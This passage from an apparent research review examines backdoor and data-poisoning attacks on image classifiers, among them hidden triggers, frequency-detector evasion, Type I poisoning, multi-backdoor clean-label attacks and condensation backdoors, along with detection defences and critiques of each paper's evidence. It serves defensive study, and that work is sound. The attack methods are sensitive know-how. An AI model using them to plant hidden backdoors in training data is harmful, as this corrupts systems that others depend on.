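Zhang and colleagues also report that a similar attack by Li and colleagues, which uses a different trigger for each picture, failed when Zhang's group tried it on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had used only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have far more room for a hidden message than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32. Zhang and colleagues designed a competing method, so their result needs an independent check.

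Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since put coloured edges in correctly labelled poisoned images, using different colours to plant several backdoors at once.

### Training the trigger and the network together

The triggers described so far are fixed before the victim starts training. In *Perceptual Similarity-Based Multi-Objective Optimization for Stealthy Image Backdoor Attack* (*Journal of Computer Research and Development*, 2024), Zhu, Wang and Sun of Harbin University of Science and Technology instead let the trigger and the backdoored network adapt to each other.

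A generator $g$ produces noise for each picture, and the attacker adds one-twentieth of it:

$$x' = x + 0.05\,g(x)$$

Zhu, Wang and Sun call the factor 0.05 the "poisoning rate" (投毒率), but it sets the strength of the noise, not the share of poisoned images.

To keep the noise hidden, they penalise perceptual distance, a measure intended to match human judgement better than a comparison of single pixels. It compares the feature maps that a trained network computes from two pictures:

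$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l \odot \big(y^l_{hw}(x)-y^l_{hw}(\tilde{x})\big)\big\|^2$$

$y^l_{hw}$ is the list of values at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, scaled to a standard length. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's maps, and $w_l$ weights some maps more than others. The researchers apply the penalty to the picture with the full noise, $\tilde{x} = x + g(x)$, although the attack uses only a twentieth of it. This makes the requirement stricter than necessary for the poisoned picture.

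Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator adjusts its noise to reduce the sum of the classifier's error in assigning noisy pictures to the target class and ten times the perceptual penalty. In the second, the classifier learns to label clean pictures correctly and assign noisy ones to the target class. After 60 passes over the data, the researchers freeze the generator and train the classifier for another 500 passes.

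The classifier's two tasks can pull its weights in different directions. Let $g_1$ be the gradient for clean pictures and $g_2$ the gradient for noisy ones. At each step, the researchers give the clean task a weight $\alpha$ and the backdoor a weight $1-\alpha$, choosing $\alpha$ so that the combined gradient is as short as possible:

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2-g_1)^\top g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}, \quad \text{limited to values from 0 to 1}$$

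Suppose the clean and backdoor gradients are at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1. Then the clean gradient's weight, $\alpha$, is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, and the backdoor gradient's weight is 0.9. The combined gradient has components of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the clean direction and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the backdoor direction. A small descent step with this gradient lowers both losses equally, in proportion to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the clean loss and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the backdoor loss. With fixed weights of one half, the clean loss would fall nine times as fast as the backdoor loss.

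The attack success rate rounded to 100% on all four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Clean accuracy was the same as with two earlier attacks: WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and LIRA, which also trains a noise generator. SSIM ranged from 0.986 on MNIST to 0.9998 on CIFAR-10. In a harder version, the attack maps each class to a different false class, as in the BadNets attack that moved every digit up by one. The success rate in this version was 78% on CelebA and 94% to 99% on the other three datasets, about equal to clean accuracy in each case.

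Eight people also tried to sort 100 road-sign pictures into originals and poisoned ones. They were right 40% to 54% of the time, averaging 47%, which is no better than guessing.

This attack requires control of training, although the paper describes an attacker who can inspect the network beforehand but cannot control the loss or the training schedule. In the paper's algorithm, the attacker trains the classifier, sets the weights of its two losses and delivers the finished network. Every picture the algorithm samples enters training twice, once clean and once with noise, so there is no poisoning rate to compare with those of the other attacks. The 100% success rate therefore applies to Gao and colleagues' category of attackers who control the whole process. It doesn't show that a victim who trained normally with a few of these noisy pictures in the data would end up with a backdoor.

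### Hiding from a frequency detector

A picture can also be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry gradual shading to fine ones that carry sharp detail. Many triggers add fine detail that is hard to see in the picture but stands out in a plot of each wave's strength. Some defenders train a detector on such plots.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, designed an attack called DUBA to pass both inspections. This is a different team from the survey's, with members at China University of Petroleum (East China), Hunan University and Zhejiang University. They take the fine detail of one fixed picture, a dog's ear in most experiments, and mix it into the image to be poisoned. Each wave in the resulting picture $\tilde{x}$ has a strength and a position. The researchers keep the positions, which carry most of the visible structure, and restore the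 strengths of the original $x$:

$$x' = F^{-1}\big(\text{strengths of } x,\ \text{positions of } \tilde{x}\big)$$

$F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. A blending step then removes the faint lines this leaves, and a random mask deletes parts of the trigger. As in Chen and colleagues' speckle attack, the trigger is weaker in the training images than in the images that later activate the backdoor.

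In DUBA, the attacker supplies only data. The success rate was 99% or more in nearly every test across four datasets and three network designs, with SSIM scores of 0.96 to 0.98. However, Gao and colleagues don't report what share of the training set they poisoned. That share can greatly affect whether an attack works, as Poison Ink failed when only 1% was poisoned.

The frequency detector flagged 91.7% of BadNets pictures, 96.4% of blended ones and 49.96% of DUBA's. Gao and colleagues count DUBA as having escaped detection because its figure is below half, but that depends on how many clean pictures the detector also flags. If it flags half of those too, it does no better than chance on DUBA. If it flags very few, a defender who finds 250 of 500 poisoned pictures has plenty of evidence of an attack.

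*Research of Invisible Backdoor Attack Based on Interpretability* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, focuses on where to put the trigger. The researchers choose pixels with an interpretability algorithm, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the network's answer, and then change those pixels randomly. They describe backdoor attackers as people who release a finished model, so the method may assume control of more than the data. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They conclude from an SSIM of nearly 0.99 that a person looking at the pictures could not identify the poisoned ones.

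### Why a high similarity score isn't enough

That conclusion doesn't follow, because of the way SSIM works. A program slides a small window over the original picture and the altered one. At each position it compares the average brightness of the two patches ($\mu$), their contrast ($\sigma$, the standard deviation) and the extent to which light and dark fall in the same places ($\sigma_{xx'}$, the covariance):

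$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero in flat, dark patches. The score for the whole picture is the average over all positions.

This average can hide a small but obvious change, such as a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture. A window of 11 by 11 pixels, a common choice, fits in 22 × 22 = 484 positions, and only nine of them touch the square. The other 475 score exactly 1, so even if the nine scored zero, the picture would score 475/484, or about 0.98.

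Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this. They showed 30 volunteers a clean picture next to its poisoned version and asked which was clean. People who cannot tell the two apart will choose wrongly about half the time. The table gives the results for ImageNet pictures, along with the attack success rate without any transformation and under the most damaging one.

| Trigger | SSIM | Wrong choices by volunteers (%) | Attack success, untransformed (%) | Attack success, worst case (%) |
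|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch (BadNets) | 0.9921 | 0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Blended pattern | 0.7921 | 0 | 100 | 69.7 |
| Wave | 0.8988 | 0 | 100 | 51.8 |
| Reflections (Refool) | 0.7701 | 0 | 99.4 | 92.0 |
| Least significant bits | 0.9975 | 51.7 | 97.3 | 0.9 |
| Poison Ink | 0.9915 | 53.3 | 98.5 | 96.1 |

The white patch has a slightly higher SSIM than Poison Ink, yet the volunteers spotted the patch every time and could not spot Poison Ink at all. Gao and colleagues' DUBA also has a lower SSIM than the white patch on all four of their datasets. Zhu, Wang and Sun describe the noise in LIRA's pictures as easy to see, yet they measured an SSIM of 0.96 or more for LIRA.

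Another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), has the same defect. It depends on the squared error averaged over all pixels, and a higher value means a smaller error. Li and colleagues measured 27.2 decibels for their hidden noise and 45.8 for a faint white square, but they note that the square is still obvious on dark backgrounds. The square covers only 0.8% of the pixels, so it hardly affects the average.

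Tests with people are better evidence, but they have to match how people review datasets. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers saw both versions side by side, whereas someone reviewing a dataset sees only one. This makes the result stronger for Poison Ink but less fair to Refool, whose reflections are meant to look like part of the scene. A better test of Refool would mix its pictures with photographs that contain real reflections. The results may also be based on fewer answers than the 1,500 per method that Zhang and colleagues mention. Every rate they report is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which would be very unlikely with that many answers.

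Except for Refool and the attack by Tang and colleagues, the methods described here relabel pictures from other classes, so a reviewer can spot the false labels no matter how faint the trigger is.

Relabelling the poisoned pictures also enlarges the target class. Li and colleagues' ImageNet set had 500 training pictures in each of its 200 classes. Poisoning 10% of it adds 10,000 pictures to the target class and leaves about 450 in each of the others. A defender could notice that just by counting labels. Even at the 2% rate, the target class would be about five times as large as any other. Collections gathered from the web often have classes of uneven size, which would make the excess less suspicious.

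For dirty-label attacks, then, an invisible trigger helps mostly after training. A picture submitted to the trained network has no label, so a person inspecting it can judge only by the pixels. Zhang and colleagues say they want the poisoned picture to escape human inspection when the attacker uses the backdoor.

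## What other kinds of poison does the Chinese literature describe?

Most of the attacks described so far change a picture as little as possible. In *Type I poisoning attack and its feature analysis*, Wang, Chen and Huang (2025) instead propose changing a picture so much that people see a different object in it, while the network's answer stays the same. The three researchers work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Harbin Institute of Technology*.

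### A 3 that becomes an 8

The terms Type I and Type II come from statistics, where they refer to false positives and false negatives. If faint noise stops a network from recognising a 3, that is a false negative. Wang and colleagues call this weakness oversensitivity (过灵敏), and they class the existing clean-label attacks as Type II because those attacks exploit it. If someone redraws the 3 as an 8 and the network still classifies it as a 3, that is a false positive, and they call the weakness laziness (过懒惰). Huang had earlier helped to design an attack that exploits laziness in trained networks, and Type I poisoning applies the same idea to the training set.

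In their example, the attacker wants a network that tells 3s from 8s to classify one particular 3, the target image, as an 8. The attacker redraws some training pictures of 3s until they look like 8s to people, but preserves the features the network uses to recognise a 3. A human checker therefore labels the redrawn pictures "8", although they lie around the target in feature space. Training the network to classify them as 8s moves the decision boundary, so that the target ends up on the 8 side.

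The redrawing tool is a supervised variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder draws a picture from such a list. In the variational kind, nearby lists give similar pictures, so changing $z$ a little at a time can gradually turn one digit into another. The supervised kind adds a classifier, $f_2$, which predicts the class from $z$ and stands in for the human checker. If $f_1$ is the network under attack, the redrawn picture $x'$ has to satisfy

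$$f_1(x') = f_1(x), \qquad f_2(x') \neq f_2(x)$$

The attacker starts with the list for a real 3 and adjusts it in small steps to reduce

$$J = -y'\log f_2(z) + \alpha\big(1-f_{\text{dis}}(z)\big) + k_t\, J_1\big(f_{\text{dec}}(z), y\big) + \gamma\|z\|^2$$

- The first term is small when $f_2$ assigns the new class $y'$, here "8".
- The second is a penalty from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated material from real material.
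- In the third, $J_1$ is the loss of the network under attack for the original class $y$. It stays small as long as that network still answers "3" for the decoder's picture, $f_{\text{dec}}(z)$.
- The fourth discourages extreme values of $z$, for which the decoder may not draw anything sensible.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 0.0001. They increased $k_t$ during the process, so the picture can change freely at first and the network's output matters more later. Each step needs the gradient of $f_1$, so the attacker must have the victim's network or a surrogate model.

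The formula contains no term for the distance to the target image. Its third term only keeps the network's answer at "3", and a picture can meet that condition while lying far from the target in feature space. The paper also mentions a measure of the distance between the features of the original and redrawn pictures, but leaves it out of this formula. The poison may end up around the target because the attacker starts from similar 3s, but the formula as printed does not guarantee this.

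### A new poison, or a new way to make it?

Wang and colleagues argue that Type I poison differs in nature from feature collision, in which the attacker slightly alters a picture from one class so that its feature vector lands next to the target's. They explain the difference with a model of three independent features. People classify pictures by features 1 and 2, and the network by features 1 and 3. Suppose people and the network each add up their two features and call the picture a 3 if the total is positive. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

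| Picture | Features 1, 2, 3 | Total for people | Total for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 ("3") | 2 ("3") |
| Type I poison, made from such a 3 | 1, −3, 1 | −2 ("8") | 2 ("3") |
| Ordinary 8 | −1, −1, −1 | −2 ("8") | −2 ("8") |
| Feature collision, made from such an 8 | −1, −1, 3 | −2 ("8") | 2 ("3") |

The Type I attacker starts from a 3 and changes the feature that only people use, while the feature-collision attacker starts from an 8 and changes the feature that only the network uses. Both end up with a picture that people see as an 8, labelled "8", that the network scores like the target. Type I is therefore a new way to make the kind of poison that Shafahi and colleagues made in 2018. Wang and colleagues' general formula for poisoning is also the feature-collision formula, with the weight on the other term.

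The digit example makes the two kinds of poison seem more different than this. It describes conventional poison as a slightly altered 3 that keeps the label "3" but has features like those of an 8. Training on such pictures would teach the network to answer "3" for 8-like features, which would make it more likely to misread 8s, whereas the attacker wants it to read a 3 as "8".

The paper also says that Type I poison is easier to hide. In a face-recognition system, reviewers may check pictures of an important person most closely, and the Type I attacker poisons only pictures of other people. But feature collision has the same advantage, since it also leaves pictures of the target's class unchanged.

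How the attacker makes the poison could still affect whether blurring works against it. A feature-collision picture must stay close to a real 8, and its effect comes from faint changes that blurring may destroy. A Type I picture can be anything the decoder can produce, so its effect need not depend on fine detail.

Training can undo the two poisons in different ways. Feature collision fails if the network stops relying on feature 3, and something like this happened to the single poison of Shafahi and colleagues when the victim retrained every layer. Type I poison fails if the network starts to use feature 2, because it can then distinguish the redrawn 8s from the target. Wang and colleagues write that Type I poisoning encourages the network to learn the features it lacks, which would defeat the attack if it happened thoroughly. The paper does not compare the two attacks on the same networks,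 so it is unclear which correction a network makes more readily.

### What the CIFAR-10 test measured

Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10's 60,000 images 4:1:1, leaving 40,000 for training. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or 40 images. If all 40 carry the same label, as in the digit example, they make up about 1% of that class. The researchers attacked each of five network designs 577 times.

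| Network | Attack success (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 79.57 | 93.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.46 | 92.58 |
| ResNet50 | 76.64 | 95.87 |
| ResNet18 | 75.21 | 96.32 |
| VGG16 | 71.64 | 94.90 |

With 577 attempts, chance can move a rate by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so it could explain most of these differences. The gap between VGG16 and ConvNet is probably real. Three of the five rates don't match any whole number of successes in 577 attempts, under any rounding. For ResNet50, 442 successes would give 76.60% and 443 would give 76.78%. Perhaps the rates are averages over several runs, or the number of attempts varied.

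The success rates compare well with the roughly 60% that Shafahi and colleagues reached with the same share of CIFAR-10 poisoned, but the comparison is loose. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the victim network was trained from random weights or fine-tuned from an existing network, and several earlier targeted attacks succeeded or failed depending on that choice. Training from scratch for each of the 2,885 attacks would have needed a great deal of computing, so fine-tuning seems more likely, but that is a guess.

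The paper also doesn't measure whether the attack lowers clean accuracy, because its accuracy figures are for networks without poison. It reports no test in which people looked at the redrawn pictures. Its claim that the labels look right is based on $f_2$, and a decoder can get a dog or a truck wrong much more easily than a digit.

The researchers then tried four defences on ResNet50. Gaussian smoothing blurs the picture, mixup averages two training pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another, and CutOut blanks out a square. The "defence success rates" were 17.85% for smoothing, 22.86% for mixup, 19.53% for CutMix and 24.21% for CutOut.

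The paper does not define this rate. If it is the share of all attacks that failed, the defences achieved nothing, because 23.36% of the attacks on ResNet50 fail without any defence, and three of the four figures are below that. If it is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence stopped, the attack success rate fell from 76.64% to between 58% and 63%. The attack would remain a serious threat in either case.

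Wang and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that Type I poisoning makes the mainstream defences ineffective. All four methods they tested smooth, mix or cover training pictures so that faint patterns lose their effect. A poison that does not depend on faint patterns would be expected to survive them. The researchers tested no method that searches the training set for poisoned pictures. A picture labelled "8" that sits among the 3s in feature space has the same mismatch for a detector to find as a feature-collision picture.

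The experiments also did not test a feature-collision attack against the same four defences. Without that control, the low figures cannot establish that Type I poison is fundamentally different from the older kind, which was one of the two questions the experiments were meant to answer. The "existing" defences are those available in 2022, since the journal received the paper in December 2022, accepted it in February 2023 and printed it in September 2025.

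### Several backdoors with correct labels

One network can hold several backdoors, and some Chinese groups have sought finer control over which class each one produces. *CMBA* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker send different source classes to different target classes and use "escape" classes to limit the backdoor's reach. But adding target classes usually made the poison easier to notice. According to *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier attacks with several target classes all used false labels, and most required extremely high poisoning rates.

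Yin and colleagues designed a clean-label alternative. *Clean-label multi-backdoor attack method based on feature regulation and color separation* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Computer Applications*) describes another, which uses coloured outlines as triggers, as Poison Ink does. A network learns to hide outlines of one colour in pictures from one target class and outlines of another colour in pictures from a second. After the victim has trained on these pictures, the attacker can choose a new picture's class by choosing the colour of its edges.

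The attack faces two obstacles. First, as is usual with clean-label backdoors, a network is unlikely to learn a trigger from pictures it already recognises. Tang and colleagues add adversarial noise, as Turner and colleagues had done, and use a surrogate model to help train the hiding network, so that the outline becomes a more prominent feature. Second, two outlines of the same picture differ only in colour, so the victim's network may confuse them. They therefore choose clearly distinct colours and tie each one to a training goal of full confidence in a single class.

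With one backdoor, the attack success rate was 99.15% on CIFAR-10, 99.90% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 98.33% on GTSRB, which is 7.94, 1.70 and 8.61 percentage points higher than the next best method on each dataset. Attacks may succeed less often when the poisoned images have correct labels. On CIFAR-10, Poison Ink's success rate was 99.92% in its usual form but 55.20% in a second version, which apparently used correct labels.

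The ImageNet pictures show how much harder it is to plant two backdoors than one. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Method | One backdoor | Two backdoors, average | Two backdoors, weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave (Barni and colleagues) | 50.45 | 28.08 | 13.97 |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 63.00 | 46.12 | 32.44 |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.51 | 57.97 | 51.40 |
| Coloured edges (Tang and colleagues) | 99.90 | 94.60 | 91.60 |

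The three older methods lose 17 to 22 points when the attacker adds a second backdoor, while the coloured-edge method loses about five. None of the older methods was designed for this task, so they are weak baselines.

The surrogate model explains much of the result. Without it, a single backdoor still worked 97.1% of the time, but with two backdoors the average success rate fell to 49.47%, and the weaker one worked only 24.38% of the time. A network apparently learns one coloured outline without much help, but doesn't reliably separate two unless the attacker has tuned the pictures for that purpose.

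The paper reports two different results for the full method with two backdoors. In the comparison with other methods, the weaker backdoor scores 91.60% and the average is 94.60%. In the surrogate-model test, the weaker one scores 94.60% and the average is 96.10%. The attack works well in both versions, and both imply a score of 97.60% for the stronger backdoor, so the arithmetic doesn't show which is right. The lower pair is probably correct, because the abstract reports a lead of 36.63 points over the next best method, which is the difference between 94.60% and Sleeper Agent's 57.97%. Somebody may have copied the average into the wrong column of the surrogate-model table.

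The amount of poison the attack needs seems to vary by dataset. The headline success rates for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB come from a poisoning rate of 2%. At 0.5%, the attack still succeeded 95.24% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95.10% on the ImageNet pictures, but only 48.37% on the road signs in GTSRB. The GTSRB rate rose to 96.93% when the poisoning rate was 1%.

A rate of 10% raised attack success to 100% on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pictures but lowered clean accuracy by 6.49 and 10.09 points respectively. These losses suggest that the rate is a share of the whole training set. With ten equal classes, 10% of the set is the entire target class, so the network would never train on a clean picture of that class. If it then failed to recognise any clean pictures of the class, it would lose about ten points. On this reading, the 2% rate means altering a fifth of the class. The same reading can't easily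 hold for GTSRB, where an average class contains only 2.3% of the pictures, so the rates may not be comparable between datasets.

### Poison made of synthetic pictures

A Type I attacker generates poison images with a neural network instead of altering photographs. Liang, Hao and Chen (2023), in *Poisoning attack toward visual classification model*, also used generated images, which they produced with a generative adversarial network and mixed with real ones. They hid triggers by steganography, which several of the invisible triggers also use.

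Their attack success rate was 56.53%, against 52.13% for BadNets, 53.63% for TrojanNN and 54.03% for DeepPayload. Other researchers have repeatedly measured rates near 100% for BadNets with false labels, so this test must differ from the usual one in some important way. The four-point lead over BadNets is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger elsewhere.

In separate comparisons, adding the steganography raised the success rate from 54.24% to 58.27%, and adding the generated pictures raised it from 50.24% to 61.27%, so the generated pictures seem to matter more. The planned training sets alone would not show how many generated pictures an attacker needs, because Liang and colleagues increased the poisoning rate and the share of generated pictures together. The poisoning rate rose from 3% to 30% of a 50,000-picture training set, while the share of generated pictures among the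 poisoned ones rose from 5% to 70%.

In another attack, every picture in the training set is synthetic. Dataset condensation replaces a large collection with a few artificial pictures per class, so that a network trains faster. The artificial pictures need not resemble anything. They only need to push the weights in roughly the same direction as the real ones would. The standard method adjusts the condensed pictures $S_y$ of each class $y$ to minimise

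$$\sum_y D\big(\nabla \ell(X_y, y),\ \nabla \ell(S_y, y)\big)$$

$X_y$ stands for the real pictures of the class, $\nabla\ell$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and $D$ for the distance between two gradients.

An earlier attack, NaiveAttack, stamps a trigger on some of the real pictures before condensing them. The trigger is faint compared with the rest of the picture and tends to get lost. Traces of it can also end up in the condensed pictures of other classes, which confuses the association between the trigger and its target class. *Dataset condensation backdoor attack based on separated triggers and multiple comparisons* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that deals with both problems by never putting the trigger on a picture. Two of the researchers, Huang Rong and Jiang Xueqin, also worked on the coloured-edge attack.

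Jiang and colleagues treat the trigger $P$, a pattern as large as a whole picture, as a separate training example. For the target class $c$, the condensed pictures must reproduce the gradient of the real pictures plus a small share $\alpha$ of the trigger's:

$$D\big(\nabla\ell(X_c,c)+\alpha\nabla\ell(P,c),\ \nabla\ell(S_c,c)\big)$$

For every other class, they subtract the trigger's share:

$$D\big(\nabla\ell(X_y,y)-\alpha\nabla\ell(P,y),\ \nabla\ell(S_y,y)\big)$$

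If the target class is "aeroplane", training on the condensed aeroplanes changes the weights roughly as if the victim had also trained on the bare trigger labelled "aeroplane". Training on the condensed cats makes the network less likely to classify the trigger as "cat". In most experiments $\alpha$ was 0.007. Another set of terms repeats the matching for the target class with deliberately wrong labels, to extract more information from the trigger.

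Before condensing, the attacker also adapts the trigger, which begins as random noise, until its gradient resembles that of real pictures from the target class. During this stage, the attacker cuts the trigger into four blocks and enlarges each to full size, so that four times as many pixels receive a gradient. In a test of the separate components, matching and subtracting gradients added 54.6 points to the attack success rate, adapting the trigger added 20.7, and enlarging the blocks added 11.

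With ten condensed pictures per class, the attack success rate was at least 99.9% for all combinations of four datasets and six network designs. On CIFAR-100, the lowest rate was 99.1%. The attacker could also weaken the trigger to a tenth of its strength at test time and still succeed about 90% of the time.

However, these networks classify clean pictures poorly, with an accuracy of between 28% and 38% on CIFAR-10. Condensation causes this loss, since networks trained on unpoisoned condensed pictures did about equally badly, so the low accuracy doesn't reveal the poison. But networks this inaccurate have few practical uses, which makes attacks on them less of a threat until condensation improves.

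The attack also has limits. With one condensed picture per class, the success rate was 29.8%. When the attacker condensed the pictures with the larger VGG11 network and the victim trained a ConvNet on them, the success rate was 37.2%. Pictures condensed with the five smaller designs transferred much better, with success rates of 91% or more on every other design.

The comparison with earlier attacks also needs caution. DoorPing, which readjusts the trigger in every round of condensation, was supposed to improve on NaiveAttack, but in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues it did worse in 23 of 24 comparisons. Either DoorPing is sensitive to its settings or the re-implementation was poor, so the large lead over DoorPing may be partly an artefact.

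The attacker in this scenario is unusual in controlling the condensation and supplying the whole training set, either as a contractor or by publishing the condensed pictures for download. The victim still trains as they like. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when an honest owner condenses a large collection that somebody else has poisoned. NaiveAttack comes closest to that case, because it applies ordinary condensation to stamped pictures. Its success rates of 61% to 88% on CIFAR-10 suggest that condensing a poisoned dataset does not remove the poison.

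Human review helps little here. All condensed pictures are blurred, whether or not they contain a trigger, so a reviewer can hardly judge whether a label such as "frog" is correct. Jiang and colleagues showed each of 40 people 100 pairs of pictures, with one clean and one poisoned picture in each pair. The participants picked the poisoned one in 38% of cases and the clean one in about 38%, and could not decide in the other 24%.

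The researchers report that their attack also withstood a range of automatic defences, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and retrains the rest, left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 31% to 36% and attack success at 100%, so the backdoor survived. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the network under the guidance of a cleaned copy, also left attack success at 100%, but it reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the level of chance with ten classes. A network that answered "aeroplane" for every picture would produce the same two figures, so this result may show only that the defence ruined the network.

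A detector that looks for unusual fine detail in the pictures given to the trained network failed on the three colour datasets. But on the greyscale Fashion-MNIST dataset, it caught every picture with a trigger and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the clean ones.

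## Can poisoned images be found in the training set?

A defender who has the training set can search it for poison before putting any network to use. The defender usually starts by training a network on the whole set, then passes every training image through it and records each image's feature vector. Within each class, the defender looks for a subgroup whose vectors differ from the rest, removes those images, and retrains from scratch on the remainder.

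Some defenders search for poisoned images by using the backdoor those images create. In the raw data, a truck stamped with the trigger and labelled "aeroplane" is one odd picture among thousands. But once a network has learned the trigger, the stamped trucks, frogs and ships in the aeroplane class all produce a strong response that clean aeroplanes don't. Other defenders change the training so that the network never learns the backdoor, or try to reconstruct the trigger from a trained network.

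### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first methods of this kind. (This is a different team from the one that blended speckle into faces.) The method takes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for each image and compresses them to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers are a poor guide to similarity. It then divides each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns every image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

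As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means finds two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. The defender therefore needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the images in that cluster. Divide the number that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other class. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. If only 7 of 750 "aeroplanes" come back as aeroplanes and 675 come back as trucks, the ratio is 0.01.
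- **Size.** Clean classes tend to split into roughly equal halves, so a small cluster is suspicious. But some clean classes split 70 to 30.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score compares each image's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the other cluster, $b$, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Clean classes averaged 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so the two ranges overlap.

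Reclassification worked best, though it requires an extra training run. It also reveals which class the poisoned images came from.

On MNIST with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. To test whether a varied class would split by its natural differences instead, the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it. Accuracy stayed at 99.9%. On road signs the method made no mistakes, but it was tested only under heavy poisoning, at 15% and 33% of the target class, because the backdoor did not work at 10% or less.

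A defender who finds the poisoned images can also correct their labels and continue training the same network. On MNIST, this took 14 passes over the relabelled images, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the whole training set. The continued training reduced the error rate for each digit, measured on clean and triggered images together, from 31–35% to 1.6% or less.

### Scoring images along one direction

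Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of dividing the class. Let $f(x_i)$ be the feature vectors of the images with one label and $\bar f$ their average. The defender subtracts the average from each vector, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. The score is

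$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from each class, and retrains the network.

This works if the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average feature vectors of the poisoned and the clean images. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of

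$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

along the line that joins the averages. If this is large compared with the natural variance, $v$ points roughly along that line and the poison scores high. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups when $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages have to lie about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

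In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000, with triggers as small as one pixel. In the main results, the search missed at most 7 of 500 poisoned images and between 0 and 57 of 250. Most of the misses came from weaker backdoors. The attack with 57 misses had succeeded only 74% of the time, while the search found every poisoned image from attacks that succeeded more than 97% of the time. After retraining, the networks misclassified triggered images about as often as a network trained without poison.

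Applied as written, the method removes many clean images. With an assumed limit of 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 are clean. Even so, clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

### Correcting for natural variation

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found a range in the number of poisoned images where an attack works but the 2018 scoring method fails. An attack using a single-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class succeeded 63% of the time. With about 64 to 256 poisoned images, the scoring method removed clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than an undefended one.

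The method fails there because clean images vary more in some other direction. For example, clean images might have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction in feature space and 1 along a second, while 5% of the class is poison that lies 6 units away along the second. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71. But the variance in the first direction is 100, so the method searches along that direction, where the poison appears ordinary.

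SPECTRE rescales the space so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening:

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(h_i-\hat\mu)$$

Here $h_i$ is a feature vector, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean images. In the example, the first direction now has a variance of 1 and the second still has 2.71, so the poison stands out.

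The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so an ordinary average would include the poison. Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, which is designed to stay accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. Its accuracy is guaranteed if the clean data follow a bell-shaped distribution and the number of images grows with the square of the vector's length. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that means millions of images, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. They therefore first reduce the vectors to far fewer directions. A separate routine chooses how many to keep, because the method can miss the poison with too few and the estimate can become inaccurate with too many.

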